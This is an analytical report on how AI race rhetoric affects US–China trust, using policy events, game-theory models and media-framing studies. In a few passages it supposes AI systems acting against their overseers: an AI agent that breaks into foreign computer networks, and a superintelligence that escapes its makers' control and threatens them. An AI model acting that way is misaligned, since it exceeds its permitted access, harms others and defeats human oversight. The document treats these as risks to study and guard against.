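# Competitive framing in AI policy and its effect on trust between states

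## What competitive framing is and how it could damage trust

Competitive framing in AI policy means describing artificial intelligence mainly as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses. American officials often do this, usually by describing a race against China. Critics say this language makes rival governments trust each other less, which makes them less likely to cooperate on dangers they share. Defenders reply that officials are describing a rivalry that already existed.

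On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Two days later the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Beijing confirmed both through its state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the agreement alongside President Donald Trump's view that the main thing in the AI race is beating China.

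The speech and the agreement do not necessarily conflict. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a top State Department official, had said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with other countries on some specific problems. A hotline between two capitals does not create a supranational body. Rivalry with China is part of the objection, however. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration complained in its AI Action Plan of growing Chinese Communist Party influence over international governance efforts. The speech also cannot have done much to shape the deal, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before.

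It is unclear from this episode whether years of talk of an AI race made the agreement smaller than it would otherwise have been. Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The agreement could be so limited because the two governments distrusted each other, or because there was little they wanted to agree on.

### Frames and races

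A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some features over others, and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Suppose a Chinese company releases a strong new model. A race frame emphasizes that the American lead has shrunk, while a safety frame emphasizes that one more system now exists whose failures could cross borders. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they point to different policies.

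The most common kind of competitive framing is the race, in which states compete to reach a goal first. *Against the new space race*, an essay on comparisons between AI and the Cold War contest in space, describes a rhetoric in which one country wins and reaps the major benefits while the others fall behind. It objects to the zero-sum assumption that one country's gain must be another's loss. Much of AI is not zero-sum. For example, a country that is second to build software for reading medical scans can still use it.

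Calling AI competition an arms race also implies that the prize is military. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon system. They accept, however, that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications. The label may therefore fit military uses such as targeting software quite well, but it hardly applies to civilian uses such as hospital software.

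A writer's reason for using the frame also matters. *Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted articles by purpose. Some writers invoke competition to motivate a change in policy, some to explain the state of the world, and some to criticise the frame itself. A simple search for the word "race" would find a senator who says the country must win, a reporter who writes that two countries are racing, and an academic who deplores the metaphor, though only the senator is doing what the critics chiefly worry about.

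### Trust, liking and verification

Trust between states here means one government's belief that another would return cooperation and not exploit it. The incident channel, for example, depends on this trust. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into Chinese computer networks. A prompt warning would let the Chinese government limit the damage, but it would also reveal that the company had lost control of its system, and perhaps how. The US government has good reason to send a full and early warning only if it expects the Chinese government to use the information to repair the damage, and to send similar warnings when a Chinese system goes wrong.

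Liking another state or its leader is different from trusting it. Leaders who enjoy each other's company can still expect to be cheated, and governments that detest each other can keep a bargain if each believes the other will keep it too. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes Trump as remarkably warm to Xi Jinping at the September summit, a year after escalating a trade war with China. A cordial summit like this is weak evidence that trust has grown.

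Confidence can also come from verification, and then it depends much less on beliefs about motives. An inspector who counts missiles does not have to decide whether the other side means well. At the September Council meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed verification systems through which states could assess the most advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and they ask whether states would accept the monitoring that a verifiable agreement needs. Where verification is weak, states have to rely more on their beliefs about each other's motives. If race language does damage trust, the damage therefore probably matters more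 for AI than for things inspectors can count.

### From race language to failed cooperation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of the critics' case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which warns that the race narrative, and an actual race, could encourage corner-cutting on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that when each country sees every advance by the other as a setback, neither has much incentive to coordinate on shared problems. The full claim is a causal chain with four links.

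1. Officials describe AI policy as a race against a rival state.
2. The rival government infers hostile aims from the language, or leaders at home lose room to compromise.
3. Each side takes protective steps, such as restricting trade or cutting research ties.
4. Cooperation that both governments wanted fails.

A break anywhere stops the harm, so evidence for one link does little for the chain if another gives way.

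Officials' use of race language is the easiest part of the critics' case to check, because speeches and plans are public. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation from a commission that reports to Congress on China. The commission wanted a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" AI that could match people at most mental tasks. The critics' case would be weaker if a careful count found such language mostly in headlines and company advertising rather than in government documents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh says the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost exclusively from the West. If that is right, the damage to trust should appear first in how Beijing sees Washington.

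It is much harder to tell whether Beijing draws hostile conclusions from the words. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that us-versus-them framing wins government support at home while giving China a reason to join an arms race. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. They doubt that China is racing now, but say it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. It would be good evidence if Chinese officials, ideally in private documents, named American race language as their reason for expecting bad faith. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese expectations shifted when the language changed but the policy did not. The claim that the language causes distrust would look weak if Chinese officials blamed tariffs and chip restrictions instead, or dismissed the speeches as electioneering.

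Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, made the same inference in the other direction. Brookings cites her as saying that a China which openly declares its intention to overtake America should expect Washington to respond. But China had also set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its 2017 AI plan and pledged national resources to them, so the American response cannot show the effect of words alone.

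Race language could also damage trust even if Beijing infers nothing from it. A president who has told voters that only winning counts may find that any concession looks like defeat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the arms-race narrative as a political tool that limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Its American evidence includes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". But Cruz was talking about domestic rules, and a senator who opposes those may not object to a hotline. Establishing the point would take a case where a leader withdrew or shrank an offer to a rival because colleagues or voters cited the leader's race talk against it. A leader who talked of winning and then signed agreements without political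 damage would be evidence against it, and Trump in September 2026 may be an example.

Observers can see most protective steps but often can't see why a state took them. Brookings lists several that the United States took during Trump's first term, including tighter screening of foreign investment, scrutiny of Chinese academic exchanges and more prosecutions for economic espionage. If competitive language leads to steps like these, they should follow the language and go further than the rival's actual capabilities and conduct would explain. Evidence against this would include steps that came before the language, steps that responded to a particular theft or technical advance, and harsh talk alongside looser restrictions. Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which they take as a sign that it has not consistently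 acted as though it were in a race.

The claim that lost trust prevented cooperation applies only where both governments wanted to cooperate. No global regulator for AI exists, but the Trump administration does not want one, so its absence is not by itself evidence of lost trust. Evidence for the claim would be a proposal that both sides favoured in private but that failed because one feared the other would cheat. An agreement that two governments reach while the race talk continues is evidence against it. The incident channel is such an agreement, though it may not commit either side to much.

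### Two rival explanations

Suppose race talk and distrust did turn out to rise and fall together. Two other explanations would still be standing.

One possibility is that the rivalry produces the competitive language. Two powers with large AI industries and opposed political systems will distrust each other, and their officials will talk like competitors, even if the talk doesn't cause the distrust. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), takes roughly this view of the underlying contest. It describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, meaning that whoever gets there first wins. Even *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which warns about the rhetoric, acknowledges that it "reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announced goals for global leadership.

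Ó hÉigeartaigh's later position is much less accommodating. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to human-level AI that exists in practice is mainly between American companies. The disagreement is about China's aims rather than rhetoric, but the source of the race language is still relevant. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If firms promote it because it brings them money or lighter rules, then the amount of race talk does not depend only on the amount of rivalry, and researchers have some variation they can use to separate the effects of the two.

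Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a set of essays published by Cambridge University in June, attributes the framing's power less to its accuracy than to its capacity to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. On that view, a genuine rivalry in 2026 does not prove that the competitive language of 2018 was harmless, since that language may have helped cause the rivalry. This makes the critics' claim harder to refute, which is partly a weakness.

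The other explanation is that governments judge each other by their actions, and that actions such as trade restrictions destroy trust regardless of what anyone says. Wu's report gives an example from outside AI, in which China responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need. If such measures determine how much Beijing trusts Washington, gentler language would do little to repair that trust. Separating the effects of language from those of restrictions requires cases where one became harsher without the other. Such cases are scarce because governments tend to impose a restriction and justify it on the same day.

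Critics can reply that what American officials say about winning affects how Beijing interprets a ban on selling a chip. Beijing can see the ban as a narrow precaution against military use or as one part of a plan to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Words and actions may well work together in this way, but the critics still have to answer whether Beijing would have trusted Washington more if Washington had adopted the same policies and described them differently.

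### The Security Council as a source of evidence

The Security Council is the UN's main body for peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a substantive resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly, and the president can hold a meeting on a subject of its choice. Britain did this in July 2023 for the Council's first meeting on AI, which ThePrint covered, and France did it in September 2026. The Republic of Korea circulated a concept paper before the AI debate it held as president in September 2025, according to the record in UN Transcripts. Members speak in turn, mostly from prepared statements, and the president may invite other states and outside experts. These debates usually end without a vote, so a government can state its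 views without blocking or conceding anything.

The records are unusually useful for studying trust because American, Chinese and Russian delegates address the same subject in one room within a few hours. They have done so several times since 2023, so a reader can compare what each says about the others and see whether it changes. The statements also carry their governments' authority, unlike newspaper columns. If Chinese officials hold American race language against Washington, one would expect them to say so here. But delegates mostly write their speeches before they have heard one another, so a speech seldom shows how the delegate reacted to the previous one. The choice of topic also influences what everyone says, and when China presided in May 2026, it held a meeting on *Upholding the purposes and principles of the UN Charter* (2026), a subject on which it could expect to look good. Speeches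 also commit governments to little, so a delegate who accuses a rival of seeking domination may be voicing a real fear, or may be courting the many governments that have not yet chosen whose AI to buy.

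## What models of rivalry say about words and trust

Speeches commit governments to little, but they can still affect how a rival acts. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can identify fairly exactly when this happens. A few words about winning a race can end cooperation that both states wanted, or change nothing, depending on what each state wants and what it believes about the other.

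### The security dilemma

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, as Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). People inside a country can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But a navy big enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever its owners intend. Before the First World War, British ministers correctly saw the growing German fleet as a weapon against Britain, but they often overlooked that the British fleet already threatened German trade and colonies. Two states can arm against each other in this way even though neither wants a war, and both end up worse off.

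The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's alarm as evidence of guilt, because it assumes only an aggressor would object. In 1949, for example, the US secretary of state told a senator that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s, remembering how the First World War began, were too ready to believe that Hitler had only limited grievances.

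Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could produce an intense security dilemma, mainly because of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some strategists think the first country to build it could dominate the rest. That country might, for instance, find a rival's missile submarines and leave the rival unable to answer a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government too quick to shoot in a crisis. Because AI capability is so hard to measure, two governments could also go to war, each believing it was likely to win.

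The danger comes from what the technology might do, whatever anyone says about it, though race language adds to the danger if it draws China in. Some of the remedies are technical too. Jervis thought the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and several writers cited by Rendall and colleagues want to steer research towards AI that helps defenders, though nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would allow defenders that advantage.

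### Competing from fear and competing for gain

Whether distrust is the real obstacle to cooperation depends on why a state would compete. Suppose states A and B can each cooperate, by holding back their riskiest AI work until tests show that it is safe, or race ahead with it. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins the contest but may lose control of its own system, and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

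| Trust dilemma | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Jervis describes this situation through Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. No hunter prefers rabbit to stag, so one leaves only if he thinks someone else is about to. In the same way, A does best to cooperate if the other side cooperates (a payoff of 4 against 3) and to race if the other side races (2 against 0). Joint cooperation and a joint race are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

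A's choice therefore depends on p, the chance that B will cooperate. Cooperating brings A an average of 4p, and racing brings an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Cooperating is better for A only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
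| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both cooperated. Trust doesn't help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would cooperate.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, points out that people who defend racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, then disputes that model. These defenders argue that everyone would like to stop, but whoever stops hands victory to someone worse. If they are right, the critics' claim that race language undermines cooperation mostly fails, because trust would not have produced cooperation anyway. The critics' claim requires that, at least until race language changes the situation, states are in a trust dilemma, in which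 they would cooperate if they trusted each other.

### Trust as a belief about motives

In practice A doesn't know which set of payoffs B has. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of trust for this kind of problem. Wheeler (2008) quotes Kydd's later definition of trust as a belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation". Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, Wheeler objects that real trust requires people who would give up an advantage, while the states in this theory only pursue their own. The objection may be philosophically sound, but Kydd's definition is still useful for relations between governments because it lets analysts quantify trust.

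In Kydd's model, a state is one of two kinds, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) calls benign and hostile. A benign state, or security-seeker, has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and wants to return cooperation. A hostile state, or dominance-seeker, has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and will race. Each state knows its own kind but not the other's, and A's trust in B is the probability that B is a security-seeker. We assume for now that every security-seeker cooperates, and that A puts the probability at 0.75. This is above the threshold of 2/3, so A cooperates, with an expected payoff of 3 compared with 2.75 from racing.

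Then B's president gives a speech about winning the AI race. How A should interpret it depends on how often each kind of state would produce such a speech. Suppose half of security-seekers would, perhaps to please voters, and 90% of dominance-seekers would. Out of 200 possible rivals, 75 of the 150 security-seekers give the speech, as do 45 of the 50 dominance-seekers. So 75 of the 120 speakers are security-seekers, and A's trust falls to 0.625. Cooperating is now worth 2.5 on average and racing 2.625, so A races, even though B is still more likely than not to be a security-seeker. If the president had not given the speech, A's trust would have risen to about 0.94.

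Given these habits of speech, the president's words change A's decision only if A's initial trust was within a narrow range, between about 0.67 and 0.78. A more trusting government would not race even after the speech, and a less trusting one was racing already. The critics' claim therefore applies best to rivals who partly trust each other, and nobody has measured whether Washington and Beijing are in that position.

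### Cheap talk

However, any state can easily give a speech. If 90% of each kind of state talk about winning, A hears it from 135 security-seekers and 45 dominance-seekers, so trust stays at 0.75. Defenders of race language can raise this "cheap talk" objection by saying that politicians of every kind promise to win things and that foreign governments know it.

The objection gets stronger if dominance-seekers think ahead. In both tables a state does better when its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so a dominance-seeker has good reason to sound peaceful. If only 30% of dominance-seekers used race language while half of security-seekers did, hearing it should *raise* A's trust, to about 0.83. The assumption that dominance-seekers use more race language is plausible mainly if their officials are speaking to someone other than the rival, such as voters or a legislature with money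 to spend.

But words can do damage without revealing anything about motives. A security-seeker cooperates only while it expects cooperation, so it was too generous to assume that all security-seekers cooperate. Jervis saw that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them "more likely to fear that he will defect". They are then more likely to leave their posts, which gives him more reason to leave his. Suppose that A learns nothing about B's aims from the speech, but wonders whether B now expects A to be frightened by it. With trust at 0.75, A will cooperate only if more than eight in nine security-seekers still do. If 85% do, the chance that B cooperates is about 0.64, and A races. Two states that both wanted to cooperate then fail to, because the speech changed what each expected the other to do. Experiments can test whether words shift expectations so easily, and some of them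 change only the name of the game.

Public statements may also have more serious consequences than they seem to. Yoder and Haynes write that one way a state can credibly show good intentions is to espouse a benign ideology to a home audience that would punish any departure from it. A promise to win could bind a leader in the same way. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, considers the role of investors. If firms make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate, leaders who mean to cooperate can show it simply by saying so. With AI, public statements might signal rivalry in the same way if companies build data centres because a president has promised a race.

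Race language can also change what leaders want. An official who keeps hearing that whoever wins the race will run the world may come to value racing alone at 5. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no level of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice. A much smaller increase can also end cooperation. If T is the value of racing alone, cooperation is the better choice only when trust, p, exceeds 2/(6 − T). The required trust is 0.8 when T is 3.5 and reaches 1 when T is 4. A government with a trust of 0.75 stops cooperating once T passes about 3.33.

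In this case, the harm starts within the government that uses competitive language. A government that talks itself into wanting dominance becomes the kind of state its rival was right to fear, and softer wording in speeches to foreign audiences would not fix that.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two premises held by advocates of an American crash programme: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. On those premises, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival expecting such a weapon would have reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would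 also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and it would have to improve so fast that researchers had little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to endanger American democracy. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their text, are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. By the method used for A and B, restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. If they are right about the harm of racing, a small loss of trust also hardly matters, and race language would be dangerous mainly because it hides how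 bad racing is.

In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead unless something brings the 20% below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement with verification could do this, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states can observe from outside. They concede that this may change if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or to use much less computing power.

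They also suggest that it would be enough for both sides to show they were reliably rational. That doesn't follow from their model, in which a joint race is a stable outcome between rational states. They also assume that states seek only security, which leaves out the states that seek dominance and make trust a problem in the first place.

Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper, by three researchers at the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − x) × G, where G is how much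 more first place is worth than second, and x is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one. If this gain exceeds the harm that hasty development does to both countries, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, it is a coordination game in which, as in the trust dilemma, joint caution is stable. For example, if first place is worth 10 more than second and the cautious country has a 30% chance of winning, a country gains 2 by speeding up alone. Trust then matters only if leaders put the shared harm above 2.

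Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds. If two states expect to face the same choice indefinitely, the threat of later retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the arrival of AGI ends their game, so the threat weakens as leaders come to think AGI is close. Describing AGI as a finishing line just ahead could therefore hurt cooperation even if the description expressed no hostility. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) reaches the compatible result that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

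### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control must look before a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest. In their model, a state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, which also depends on the capability gap between the two states and on how uncertain the technology is.

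When C is low, both states race. When it is very high, both pause whatever the other does. At values in between, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. In another case, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

C measures how bad leaders think a loss of control would be, relative to how good a safe win would be. For two equally capable states with fairly low uncertainty, if the winner takes everything (W = 1), trust matters when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the range is about 0.8 to 5.9. A government that puts C at 1.2 will therefore pause alongside a rival it trusts if it thinks W is 0.7, but will race regardless if it becomes convinced that the winner takes everything. Officials who talk up the prize could cause this shift.

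The researchers chose the 15% figure based on surveys of experts. In one dataset covering more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. A pause in the model is also milder than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, but does so safely. A real ban would remove the prize as well as the danger, so a state confident of winning might like it much less.

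### Whether leaders fear losing control

In all these models, leaders cooperate only if they believe that a race could end in disaster. Suppose that A's leaders value a safe victory at 5, joint cooperation at 4, and both a loss of control and being left behind at 0. They then prefer joint cooperation to racing alone only if they think a loss of control is more than 20% likely. At the 15% that Roussel and colleagues use, racing alone is worth 4.25, so the leaders face a prisoner's dilemma. At that level of risk, trust matters only to leaders who consider losing control clearly worse than losing to the rival.

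Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. They also observe that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims. They expect that policymakers with no experience of such systems will tend to dismiss them as science fiction.

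Roussel and colleagues think the fear is spreading. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks. But the letters and poll show only what scientists and voters believe, and the government steps they list date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump's second term. The incident channel of September 2026 is more recent evidence that both governments see some shared danger, though a warning line commits them to far less than a pause would.

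Raising the alarm could also backfire. Leaders who accept that superintelligence is powerful enough to escape control may conclude that it is also powerful enough to win a war, and so see both a greater danger and a greater prize. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the danger and the prize as independent, and that strategies could change if they are linked. Rendall and colleagues note that complacency about superintelligence makes leaders careless about safety but also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

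### The realist reply and costly signals

Offensive realists, who form a school of international relations theory, would say that most of this overstates how much words matter. In their view, no state can know another's intentions well enough to rely on them for its survival, so it looks at what others could do and assumes the worst. In the example, A would set p close to 0 whatever B's president says, and race language would do no harm because there would be no trust to destroy.

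The history in Jervis doesn't neatly fit the view that states judge only each other's capabilities. If they did, Britain and France should each have felt less safe when the other armed after Hitler's rise, but each felt safer. Between the wars France also saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, although realists can attribute that partly to geography. Beliefs about intentions clearly influenced some of these judgements, and what governments say is one possible source of such beliefs.

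Realists have a stronger case when states can only talk. Yoder and Haynes point out that states can do nothing else in Acharya and Ramsay's formal model, which is meant to support offensive realism. States that can also act have better ways to show what they want. Kydd proved that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for joint cooperation. Suppose that B, after the speech, opens its largest data centre to A's inspectors. A security-seeker would lose some secrecy, but a dominance-seeker would lose more because it would also give up the hidden lead it wanted. If 60% of security-seekers and only 10% of dominance-seekers would do this, A's trust rises from 0.625 to about 0.91, and A cooperates again.

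Offensive realists object that a hostile state will readily fake a small gesture, while a benign but frightened state will not dare to make a large one. In a later book, Kydd replied that a gesture of some size in between will always work, however little trust there is at the start. Both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile kind gives up a gain by showing restraint, so the benign kind is always willing to risk a little more.

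Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired the players at random, gave each the payoffs of a benign or a hostile state, and told them how likely the other was to be benign. Each pair then played two rounds, and the researchers varied how much the first was worth. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first had middling stakes, as Kydd predicted. Cooperating in the first round was also a stronger sign that a player was benign when that round was worth more. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. But when players began with little trust, benign pairs still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

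That last finding supports the case against race language more than the theory does. If repairs often fail once trust is low, language that lowers trust does lasting harm, whereas the harm from a careless speech would be brief if the right gesture could always restore trust. But students playing for small sums are a weak guide to governments, and these players exchanged no words.

A state can also reduce the amount of trust it needs. Suppose A keeps enough capacity in reserve that holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. The chance of cooperation that A requires falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so the 0.625 that remained after the speech is enough. For a similar reason, Jervis recommends inspections and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that each step risks little and shows whether the other side keeps its word. He also warns that if a state's safety comes from being stronger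 than the rest, it can use that strength to exploit them, and they will grow more fearful.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing research on how to keep AI under control would signal cooperative intentions. As a costly signal, this looks weak, because they also argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. If so, a state seeking dominance would share the research too. Sharing it might still make everyone safer, whatever it revealed about motives.

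### Which game governments think they are in

All of these results start from payoffs that researchers chose. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome between the United States and China depends on how each perceives risk and reward, but assume that both perceive them alike. Roussel and colleagues take the harm from losing control as given and leave differing beliefs to later work. Such models cannot establish what officials in Washington or Beijing think they would gain by winning or lose by waiting. A government may also not have a single view. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party competes with opponents at home, and that what helps it keep power may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

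Officials can also leave an option out. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might also build one. The writer compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, and concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. If the table for A and B also omitted joint cooperation, racing would be the sensible choice at any level of trust. Officials who think about AI only as a race could make the same omission, and their writing is the place to look for it.

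## Race language in official and expert texts

*Mainframes*, which CSET published in 2020, was an early attempt to measure how often writers describe AI as a contest. The researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from the news agency Reuters and two American publications on defence and foreign policy, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They counted an article if it described countries, firms or others as racing one another to develop AI, even in civilian fields. Qualifying phrases included "arms race", "battle for talent" and "Sputnik moment" (after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957).

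The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, though a growing share used it to call for change or criticized the frame. The Americans who most often invoked competition to demand change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Outside the United States, the people who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments. The Chinese government did not top that list, which fits the view that the race story is mainly Western, apart from Russia, but English-language publications may quote few Chinese officials.

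Competitive language peaked in 2015 relative to the amount of AI coverage. This fits poorly with a common account, given by Transformer, that American fears of losing an AI race date to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The mismatch may be partly because *Mainframes* also counted rivalry between companies.

In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues repeated the exercise for CSET on a much larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and compared the competition frame with three others.

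| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| AI replaces human workers | 688 | 0.5% |
| AI brings an economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but more than 97% of the articles used none of them. Many were financial reports or advertisements for products. More than two-fifths of the competition articles appeared in 2020 because journalists were writing far more about AI by then. The frame's share of AI coverage had stayed roughly level after an early decline.

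The search was also narrow. It looked for words such as "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it could miss a sentence with "AI" at one end and "rivalry" at the other. When the researchers checked 250 articles by hand, they found six that the search had arguably missed. At that rate, it would have missed about 2,900 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 it caught. Even with those included, only about 5% of articles would use any of the frames.

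Critics of race language might be more troubled by who was using it. Three press-release services, led by PR Newswire, supplied about 30% of the competition articles. Of the organisations these articles mentioned, more than half were companies, 17% were parts of the US government and 1.4% were foreign governments. Much of the competition language may therefore come from firms describing their business rivals. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame covers rivalry between firms as well as between states, and suggest that later studies separate the two.

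Neither count extends to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or Trump's second term, and neither covers government documents. *MDAF* (2026), which uses software to code policy texts on China, comes closer on both points, though it is not specifically about AI. It finds that policymakers increasingly described economic issues in terms of threat, competition and vulnerability after 2017. The US National Security Strategy also named China a "strategic competitor" that year. If officials were hardening their language about China on many subjects at once, it is hard to attribute much of the distrust that followed to AI race talk.

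Researchers' findings also depend on what they look for. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded official American and Chinese documents, and some company documents, for areas where the two countries might cooperate. A single government document can contain both competitive and cooperative passages, and a search for "arms race" will find only the competitive ones.

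### The wording of the national plans

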